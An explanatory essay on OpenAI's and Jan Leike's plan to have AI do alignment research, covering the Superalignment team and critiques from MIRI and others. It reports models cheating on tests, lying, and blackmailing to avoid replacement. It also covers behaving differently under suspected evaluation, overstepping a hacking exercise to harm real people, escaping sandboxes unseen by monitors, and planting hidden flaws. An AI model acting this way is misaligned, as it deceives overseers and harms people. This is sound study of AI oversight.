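# OpenAI and Jan Leike's plan to have AI do alignment research

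## What OpenAI and Leike proposed

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The hardest case is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might have no way to stop or correct such a system if it pursued the wrong goal. In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed building an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research. That AI would help align its more capable successors, so people would not have to solve the whole problem themselves.

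The plan came mainly from Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who worked on training AI from human feedback at DeepMind before leading OpenAI's alignment work from 2021. Its critics include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since the 2000s. They argue that the plan postpones the central difficulty or assumes it away.

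### Why human feedback runs out

The proposal grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI was already using to train models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Leike explained to Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2023 that people look at several samples of a model's output and say which they prefer, and their choices become the training signal.

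By 2022, OpenAI had used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT to a model a hundred times its size that had only been pretrained. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT was still some way from fully aligned, since it sometimes failed to follow simple instructions and its answers weren't always true.

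RLHF works only as far as the raters can tell good output from bad. Most people can judge a short answer to an everyday question, but finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper is much harder, and when raters miss flaws, training rewards the flawed work. A model may then learn to produce what its raters want to hear. Leike told Wiblin that the same training could teach a model either to avoid mistakes or to avoid the kind of mistakes that humans would find. Both lessons lead to much the same behavior as long as the raters catch nearly everything, and the difference starts to matter only when the work gets too hard for them to check. Better AI makes this worse, since people do not get better at checking just because the models have improved.

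### The minimal viable product

Leike proposed a way around the problem in March 2022. He argued that of all the problems there are, humanity can solve only a tiny share today, and a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may or may not be in that share. People who try to solve all of alignment at once could therefore be attempting something they cannot do. He suggested a smaller goal, a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. This MVP would be an AI aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable AI.

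Such an AI would have to be more capable than the models of 2022, but Leike thought it would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it would work much faster than a person and could try many things in parallel. He also found it much easier to recognize a promising alignment idea than to come up with one, and he wondered what the best of 100 or even a million ideas from a future language model would look like. If people can pick out the good ideas, it matters little that most of the others are poor.

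Leike also had an economic reason. He and his colleagues had more alignment projects they were excited about than researchers to pursue them. Money doesn't fix that shortage quickly, because good researchers are scarce and take years to train. But an organisation can buy computing power, and with an AI that could do the research, it could turn that computing power into progress on alignment.

Leike thought this AI would not need access to the open internet or any interaction with the outside world. It would not have to share everything it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes gave useful help. He thought existing techniques might be enough to align it, without any fundamentally new ideas from humans, as long as people could recognise a good alignment proposal. Whether they can is disputed, but Leike pointed out that if people cannot judge alignment proposals even with AI help, they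 will have the same trouble with proposals from human researchers.

### OpenAI's three pillars

In August 2022 OpenAI published the idea as its own strategy, in a post by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The strategy had three pillars: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate, and training AI to do alignment research. The first pillar used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area), but wanted to perfect it as a component of later methods.

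For evaluation, OpenAI relied mainly on recursive reward modeling. Its example was a model that summarises books. A rater who has not read the book cannot tell whether a summary is faithful without first reading the whole thing, which takes hours. So the model also writes summaries of the individual chapters, and the rater uses these to check the summary of the book. The trick depends on the helper's job being easier than the job under evaluation, and so easier for people to supervise. As Leike told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the procedure then repeats:

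1. People train an assistant, by ordinary RLHF, on the comparatively easy task of helping with evaluation.
2. People and the assistant together supervise a new system on a task too hard for people to judge alone.
3. With better assistants, people move on to supervise still harder tasks.

OpenAI had some early evidence that AI assistance helps human evaluators. It had trained a model to write critical comments on its own outputs, and on a summarisation task people who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped when OpenAI had people write summaries that were wrong but looked plausible. Another model browsed the web and supplied quotations and links so that raters could check its factual claims.

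Leike wanted a way to measure such help that would also work where nobody knows the right answers, as in alignment research. In the test he described to Filan, a person or a model inserts a subtle flaw into a piece of work, such as computer code. Researchers train one copy of a model to tell the original from the flawed version, and its accuracy indicates how much the model can detect. Then they ask the model for a written critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. If the model can detect many flaws that its critiques leave out, people should not rely on its help. Leike called the difference between the two scores the discriminator-critique gap.

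The third pillar was the same idea as Leike's MVP. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would likely be very difficult. It aimed instead for a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can. As AI took over more of the work, human researchers would increasingly shift from producing research to reviewing it, until AI did almost all of the intellectual labour. The systems would need human-level ability only in the fields that matter for the research, and OpenAI expected such fairly narrow systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones or ones much smarter than people.

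Language models looked like good candidates because they had already learned a great deal about human values from internet text and, without further training, did not act as independent agents with goals of their own. Much of alignment research also consists of writing text or code, which language models can do. OpenAI said that its 2022 models were not yet capable enough, and conceded that the least capable AI able to help might already be too dangerous to use.

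### Superalignment

The plan became a large project in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist. The team's goal, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at about the level of a human expert. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

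To align the first automated researcher, the team needed a training method that would still work on tasks people find hard to judge. Part of the plan was scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. Recursive reward modeling is one version of it. The team also planned to study generalisation, or how far good behaviour on tasks people can supervise carries over to tasks they cannot.

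Next, the team would validate the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and automating interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Finally, it would stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods detected them.

Leike told Wiblin that some of the tests used for validation have to stay out of training. An aligned AI system and one that only pretends to be aligned behave identically while people are watching. If developers train a model against the same tests they use to check it, the model may simply become good at the tests, and passing them would then be no evidence that it is aligned.

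Leike told Filan that AI would take over research one type of task at a time, rather than replace one employee after another, while people concentrated on the tasks that were left. He hoped to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the people doing the rest could then oversee a hundred or a thousand times as much research. He expected the rest of the industry to automate the ordinary machine learning engineering anyway, such as running experiments and looking at the results. His team's job was to automate the tasks particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

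Leike also thought the system could work on small, self-contained tasks, which people or a program would then piece together, so that it would never have to pursue a long-run goal. A model trained to carry out whole projects might well be more capable. But Leike was willing to give up some capability for the sake of trust, because an automated researcher, unlike a chatbot competing with other chatbots, only has to be useful to the people who run it.

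Leike wanted the first automated researchers to start by working out how to align the next version of themselves, rather than superintelligence. That version would bring more brain power to the problem and do the same for its own successor. He told Filan that he didn't really know what the eventual solution would look like, but he expected it to be quite different from anything in use in 2023 and hoped it might include formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has some property. People would stay involved even after they could no longer follow everything the AI was doing.

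Leike told Wiblin that the 20% was a share of all the computing power OpenAI then had access to or had on order, and that it was for the alignment problem, not necessarily for his team. The four years were a compromise between not knowing how much time there was and wanting a deadline the team could still meet.

In its 2022 post, OpenAI thought it could probably build AI aligned enough to advance alignment research substantially, even without fundamentally new ideas. In its 2023 post, it wrote that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence and called for scientific and technical breakthroughs. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the first was about a useful research assistant and the second was about systems much smarter than people, and Leike still described the methods for aligning the first automated researcher as continuations of RLHF. The programme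 of work changed more concretely. In 2022 OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness (keeping a model well behaved in unusual or hostile conditions), and a year later these two made up the validation step.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Leike nor OpenAI laid the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A full solution to alignment may be beyond what people can find unaided.
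2. An AI with human-level ability in the relevant fields is enough to make progress on alignment.
3. Such an AI is easier to align than a superintelligence.
4. People, with AI help, can judge the research that it produces.
5. Each generation of AI can help align the next, more capable one.

If the premises hold, the only AI that people must align without the help of an automated researcher is the first one.

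### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure became public in the middle of May 2024, and on 15 May Leike posted "I resigned" with no explanation, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned them, telling reporters that it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership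 repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It is hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short, because one of the six said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure, or whether most of it might arrive only in the fourth year, and Leike had said in 2023 that the promise was not to the team alone. It is much less doubtful that the team was short of computing power, since Leike said so publicly when he left. Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, to "continue the superalignment mission", as he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). His new team would work on scalable oversight, on using weaker supervisors to train stronger models, and on automated alignment research.

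## Can an AI be capable enough to help and still safe to use?

The plan works only if there is a level of ability at which an AI can do useful alignment research and people can still make it trustworthy. Leike thinks that level exists and that AI companies are close to it. Researchers at MIRI think that an AI able to do the research that matters would already be too dangerous to rely on.

### A researcher as good as people

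By January 2026 Leike was leading alignment research at Anthropic, and he restated his argument in an essay, *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult because it would be so much smarter than people. But he argued that people don't have to do that directly, as long as they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

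Leike thinks this is easier than aligning a superintelligence mainly because human researchers could still follow the work. Alignment research is their field, so they should be able to understand what a system of about their ability is doing. Current methods depend on this understanding, because developers write training examples, read transcripts of what a model did and decide whether it has improved. Once models act in ways people no longer understand, Leike wrote, developers would be trying to raise a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said nobody had solved it.

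He also expects the change to be gradual. Anthropic's model Claude took over more and more of his team's work during 2025, and he thinks an automated alignment researcher will result from many small improvements to similar models. Developers could then adjust their safeguards a little with each new model.

### Problems beyond human ability

Much of the argument in Leike's essay depends on the claim that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. This is hard to dispute if "human-level" means as good as the best people at every part of the work. But the claim is useful only if humans could work it out, and Leike's original reason for the plan was that perhaps they couldn't. In *alignment mvp*, his 2022 proposal, he promised only that the approach might eventually reach a full solution "if it exists".

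The two positions are compatible if what people lack is time. Suppose that alignment researchers at their present numbers would need a century. They would probably not finish before someone built a superintelligence, but an AI workforce a hundred times as productive could finish in a year. Leike probably had this kind of gap in mind, since he was complaining in 2022 of a shortage of researchers. The real gain would be smaller, because some experiments take just as long however many researchers are waiting for the result, and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. A reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes.

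Speed and numbers help much less if the solution requires an idea that no human-level mind would have. A very large number of attempts might still turn something up, and groups do solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, but that is no reason to expect success here. Leike would have to hope that a better successor could solve what people could not.

That might work, since no single generation would have to solve the whole problem, but mistakes could build up. For illustration, if each handover had an independent 99% chance of preserving the intended goals, twenty handovers in a row would all succeed about 82% of the time. At 95%, that falls to about 36%. Real handovers wouldn't be independent, because a well-aligned AI might find and repair its predecessor's mistakes, while a subtly misaligned one might deliberately pass on its own goals. And after a few generations people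 would no longer be able to follow the research, so they would lose the advantage that made the first researcher easier to align.

### MIRI's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, take up the plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. They continue the argument in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. Their objection comes to roughly this:

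1. The research that matters is research on the core problem, which is how to make a highly capable AI pursue a chosen goal and keep pursuing it as its abilities grow.
2. People who attack this problem directly tend to propose solutions that require a much deeper understanding of intelligence and how to build it. Scientists have made only a little progress towards that in seventy years.
3. An AI that could supply this understanding would be smart enough to be "dangerous, strategic, and deceptive".
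4. Developers would therefore have to align that AI before they could trust its help, and they wanted its help because they did not know how to align such an AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could not recognise a correct solution if the AI offered one, which is a separate objection.

The third step needs more explanation. An AI that understands minds well enough to redesign them could presumably work out what its overseers would believe, but being able to deceive people is different from wanting to. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is likely to want to, because developers cannot choose what it ends up wanting. They argue that training can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those it was trained on without making it friendly once it has new options. They compare this with human appetite, which led our ancestors to eat healthy meals on the savannah and leads people with modern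 technology to eat Oreos. So the objection depends on claims about both training and the difficulty of the research.

Leike would reject the second step, at least for the first automated researcher. He asks that system only to find a way to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, not to produce a complete theory of minds. People might be able to build such a system without facing the full core problem. A single AI of human ability may be no more dangerous than a single human expert, but the plan calls for a great many copies working much faster than people. Their speed and numbers would make them more useful, but also more dangerous if they were misaligned.

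OpenAI had allowed for this objection in 2022 by conceding that even the least capable useful AI might be too dangerous. In December 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to express "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish its plan, though they disagreed with the plan itself. He explained that publishing a plan makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, so that others can find inconsistencies and the company can notice when new information should change its mind. He challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans.

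Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, thought that AI would probably be able to give useful help well before it became seriously dangerous. Discussing Leike's proposal in 2022, he said that weak AI systems helping to improve alignment were a significant part of why he was optimistic. He suspected that Yudkowsky's view depended on AI starting to improve itself explosively before it became good at other kinds of research, which he thought unlikely. But he gave roughly even odds that AI would become better than people at improving AI before it brought the corresponding progress on alignment.

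### The sharp left turn

MIRI has another reason to doubt that a chain of AI systems could stay aligned. In June 2022 Soares predicted that an AI would at some point take a "sharp left turn", when its abilities would start to work well in areas far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its good behaviour would not carry over. The AI could then threaten the whole world, and would no longer be pursuing what its developers intended.

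Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes. Apes could not understand genetics, so selection worked by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand what evolution had selected them for, they did not adopt it as their goal, but kept the desires and invented condoms. Soares expects an AI to similarly keep whatever rough substitutes for the intended goal its training happened to produce.

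He expects abilities to spread further than goals because an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks. An AI that learns to reason better in one area can use the skill in others, and bad reasoning has bad results everywhere. There is no similar pressure towards the goals its developers prefer, because good reasoning is useful for almost any goal. Better reasoning may even lead an AI away from those goals. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, so a more capable AI will have more cause to abandon a trained habit of letting people switch it off.

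Soares illustrated this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets designated characters remove it from play and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities improve sharply. It still assesses situations accurately, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to deceive people when that is useful.

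Soares granted that natural selection is an imperfect comparison, since human developers can foresee the trouble and adjust their training. A month later, in a survey of other researchers' plans, he answered a stronger version of this objection, which is that every step of training can reward good behaviour as well as ability, so the two might improve together. He argued that many of an AI's abilities will come from somewhere other than training, much as modern humans get many of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than genes. This matters for Leike's plan because an automated researcher is supposed to discover things its trainers did not know.

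In his survey, Soares criticises plans that he thinks avoid the core problem or assume it away. The survey does not discuss OpenAI's plan, but one of its criticisms applies to Leike's hope of giving AI only small, self-contained tasks. The researcher Eric Drexler had proposed dividing AI into separate services, none of which would pursue goals of its own in the wider world. Soares replied that either the services would be too limited to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem by itself. Leike could answer that alignment research needs less general intelligence than Soares supposes, which brings the dispute back to how hard the research is.

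How much a sharp left turn would damage the plan depends on when it happened. If it came before AI reached human level at alignment research, developers would never get a trustworthy automated researcher. If it came later, they might get one, and its most important job would be to find a way to keep its successors aligned through the turn.

The prediction is hard to test. Soares expected models to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, giving developers a false sense of security, so good results would not change his mind. He wrote that a proper theory of intelligence might, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he did not say in advance what the thresholds were. He admitted that this was inconvenient, because his doubters would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late.

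### What the audits found

Leike's best evidence that developers can keep more capable models aligned comes from automated auditing. Anthropic gives an AI auditor a scenario to investigate, such as one where the model being tested is a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to get the model to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Leike called the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

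By the beginning of 2025, companies had started to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some researchers had warned that this could produce agents that develop their own goals and learn to hide them. Several of the new models cheated on programming tests or lied, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic.

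He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that later results contradicted the memo. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better on the alignment audits than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also made some training data specifically to target harmful actions such as the blackmail, and the measured rate of these actions fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

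This is evidence that developers can correct serious misbehaviour with fairly simple methods while models become more capable. It is weaker evidence against Soares's view, because he expected good results at this stage. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that tells its operators it will betray them one day. The company blames contaminated training data and trains the AI to stop saying so, which leaves the danger unchanged.

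Audits are also less informative if models behave differently when they suspect a test. Leike's team found that some of Opus 4.5's training data made it more likely to suspect tests. When they removed that data, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike concluded that such suspicion had some effect, but a minor one compared with the overall progress. He added that he could not speak for other companies' models.

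Newer models consider much more often whether they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let people monitor AI were weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering this need not change what a model does, but Anthropic's own auditing tools, which look at the model's internal activity, connected test awareness to an actual choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026), who reported these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that Anthropic had barely estimated how much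 this awareness affected behaviour, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without such an estimate, nobody can assume that Leike's conclusion about Opus 4.5 holds for the newer models.

Suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly,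 it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

This is a bad sign for a plan that needs trustworthy AI, even though none of it amounts to an AI secretly working towards a long-term goal, which is what MIRI fears most. An automated researcher whose reasoning is biased towards convenient conclusions could do a lot of damage without any hidden purpose.

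Another of AISI's findings is relevant to Leike's argument that people can read and understand what a human-level researcher is doing. Developers often check models by reading the reasoning they write as they work. 凤凰网 reported that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

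AISI also tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to restrict what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about a sixth of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected. If that continues, a human-level alignment researcher could be harder to check than Leike's argument suggests, even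 though its finished work lies in his own field.

### Which research speeds up first

Even a trustworthy automated researcher could arrive too late. Alignment research requires largely the same skills as ordinary machine learning research, so an AI that can do it could make models more capable before it makes them safer.

Leike acknowledged this in *alignment mvp* as one of the main downsides of his plan. People doing experimental alignment research spend most of their time on the same kind of work as other machine learning researchers, so by the time AI made significant contributions to alignment, it might already be automating the rest of the field. He thought this automation was very likely to happen anyway once models were capable enough, and argued that working on an alignment MVP would then not change the overall pace. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the plan speeds up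 AI, but it doesn't show that alignment would keep pace, which the plan requires.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares wrote that he expected AI systems to help with capabilities long before they could help with alignment. He also expected the inside of a modern AI to be a tangle of accidents and makeshift tricks. He argued that researchers who untangle it in order to direct the AI will also see where it is inefficient or works against itself, and that those faults will probably be easier to find and fix than its goals. Every advance in alignment would then give someone close to the work a way to build more capable AI, so alignment would always lag behind capabilities.

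He also thought that alignment researchers would have few chances to learn from failure. A town might make a man its mock dictator to see whether he abuses power, but the man knows his neighbours can still remove him, so the trial reveals little about what he would do with a real army. An AI that could overpower people would be in a situation that no laboratory test had reproduced, and the theory its developers relied on would have to work on the first try. Leike's gradual path gives developers many chances to correct mistakes in weaker models, but it does not remove the final step to an AI that could overpower people.

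By January 2026, Leike was less relaxed about the pace of AI progress. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself and that capabilities might soon advance much faster, which could leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

In September OpenAI said that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI said that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. It also admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself and stays aligned.

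OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. But he also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn pointed out that these two positions are hard to reconcile.

A reader of MIRI's December 2022 post had raised the same difficulty. If each model helps to align the next, developers must either hold back the next model until that work is done or be confident that nothing will go badly wrong in the meantime. The reader saw no sign that OpenAI was able to hold back. Nearly four years later, Pachocki hoped that AI companies would routinely slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place, and he wanted outside auditors and governments to enforce the companies' safety policies.

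## Can people tell good alignment research from bad?

An automated researcher would produce far more proposals than anyone could test, and many of them would be wrong. People would have to choose which ones to use in building the next model. So even if the AI is trustworthy and arrives in time, the plan also requires people, with AI help, to accurately judge research they did not do.

### Why checking could be easier than doing

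Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in a great many areas it is easier to evaluate something than to produce it, and he expected alignment research to be one of them.

His most rigorous examples come from computer science. For many problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In looser examples from everyday life, a spectator can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and a shopper can compare two phones without being able to build either. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that when a second model points to a possible bug in code, people can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it themselves.

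Leike admitted that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate. But an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, encouraged him. In it, separate committees judged the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Even so, the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept the most highly rated papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks. The committees could also agree and be wrong, since reviewers can share mistaken tastes.

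He also gave exceptions. Buyers cannot tell whether a nutritional supplement works without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor ones. Two of his caveats matter more for alignment. First, work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a new model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Second, reviewers cannot always test work by running it. If some code might help an AI escape, they have to find the danger before they run it, and rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than checking it.

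### Two versions of the claim

In the discussion that followed his 2022 proposal, Leike distinguished two claims. The stronger is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones without help, or at least never accept a bad one. If so, ordinary RLHF should in principle be enough to train the automated researcher, because the raters' approval would be a reliable signal. Leike thought the claim was probably false, though he wasn't certain it would be false for the first useful systems.

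The weaker claim is that people with AI help are better at judging alignment proposals than at producing them. Leike was generally optimistic about this, and recursive reward modeling, which uses a succession of AI assistants, depends on it.

He added that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than catching every good one, because an AI can always generate more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI writes 1,000 good proposals and 999,000 bad ones, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. They accept 900 good proposals and 9,990 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted proposals are good. The table gives the result for other reviewers.

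| Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 900 (90%) | 9,990 (1%) | 8% |
| 1,000 (100%) | 9,990 (1%) | 9% |
| 900 (90%) | about 100 (0.01%) | 90% |
| 300 (30%) | about 100 (0.01%) | 75% |

The result improves far more if reviewers almost never accept a bad proposal, even if they reject most of the good ones, than if they never miss a good one, which hardly helps. A second review with the original error rates would also help a lot, leaving 810 good proposals and about 100 bad ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first review's. If both sets of reviewers accept the same bad proposals, the second review removes none of them.

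Even if 90% of the proposals people accept are good, one in ten is bad. That error rate may be fine for ideas that researchers later test in the laboratory, but not for the proposal they rely on to align a superintelligence.

### Selecting for what fools the reviewers

The illustration so far assumes that the reviewers' error rates are fixed. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Leike's proposal that the AI's training would raise them. He wrote that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. If training the AI for approval led reviewers to accept 10% of bad proposals instead of 1%, fewer than one in a hundred accepted proposals would be good.

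Christiano replied that it was unclear how serious this problem is for alignment, because it varies between fields. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, even when nobody has stated the problem formally. In some other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and checking work is not much easier than doing it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that checking is easy in fields that have precise formulations of their basic concepts, and that alignment does not have them yet. Christiano thought such formulations would also be easier to recognise than to invent.

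Wentworth also argued that of all the possible ten-page documents that would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals, only a small fraction would be good, because being good is an additional complicated requirement. Christiano objected that the same argument applies to documents that people write, so it would imply that almost all human alignment work that looks good is persuasive but wrong. He thought that was only partly true. He agreed that in a short review it is easier to fool people than to do good work, but he expected this to change rapidly as reviews got longer and well-informed critics joined in.

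Wentworth answered that people can examine how they arrived at their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result. But an AI might think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a line of reasoning they could follow than to actually reason that way. Christiano thought it obviously wrong that better checking would make no difference until it was almost perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

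The illustration supports Christiano as long as the bad proposals stay the same, because reviewers can raise the share of good proposals from 8% to 90% without being perfect. It supports him much less if developers keep training the AI against those reviewers, since the AI will learn which mistakes they still miss. One commenter suggested training the AI to imitate alignment researchers instead of rewarding it for approval. That would remove the pressure to persuade reviewers, but the AI might not become much better than the researchers it copied.

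### What human proposals have in common with AI proposals

If people cannot judge alignment proposals, Leike reasoned, even a human researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, worried that people would be too easy to convince. He argued that they readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher was still clearly easier than designing one. Dai asked how people had learned to recognise one. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, had taken perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into finding out what a good cipher must withstand. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

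Dai's example is compatible with Leike's principle, but it makes the gap in effort between checking work and producing it look smaller. Checking a cipher is easy today because cryptographers have already done the hard work of learning how to attack ciphers. Alignment researchers have done much less of the corresponding work, and Dai thought alignment was harder than cryptography and more like philosophy.

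Another commenter responded to Leike's comparison with human research by arguing that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but people are unlikely to craft them to look safe while being unsafe. Reviewers therefore rely on the good faith of human authors, and they would need some other reason to trust an AI.

### MIRI's version

Yudkowsky and Soares consider judging proposals a secondary problem, after the danger of the AI itself. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment is so hard that researchers would be very unlikely to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest solutions from traps. They don't think the field can tell good plans from bad ones even now, when all the plans come from people, nobody is trying to fool anyone, and researchers have years to think them over.

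They add that finding flaws would not be enough. Developers who reject a flawed plan can keep asking the AI for another until they get one too complicated for them to see its flaws. This is Wentworth's selection problem again, and it can arise without further training because the developers stop at the first plan in which they find no flaws.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky called the difficulty of verification the core of his pessimism about using AI for alignment. He doubted that people could give even useful thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to alignment proposals, because an AI trained on the ratings would learn to exploit the raters. He did not exempt himself, because he had watched other people fall for arguments that did not fool him and concluded that a smarter AI could fool him too.

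Patel suggested asking the AI for a mathematical proof that its method works. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could state the theorem to be proved would already have done almost all the work. If the AI also supplied the theorem, people would have to trust its informal explanation of what the theorem meant, and a valid proof could prove the wrong thing. This is a strong objection to relying on proof for the whole problem, but proofs could still settle smaller questions that people can state, and an automated researcher would have many of those to work on.

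Yudkowsky also made an exception for interpretability, where he said people can see the results and verify that they are good, unlike in much of the rest of alignment. He proposed offering $100 billion in prizes for it.

### Some research is easier to judge

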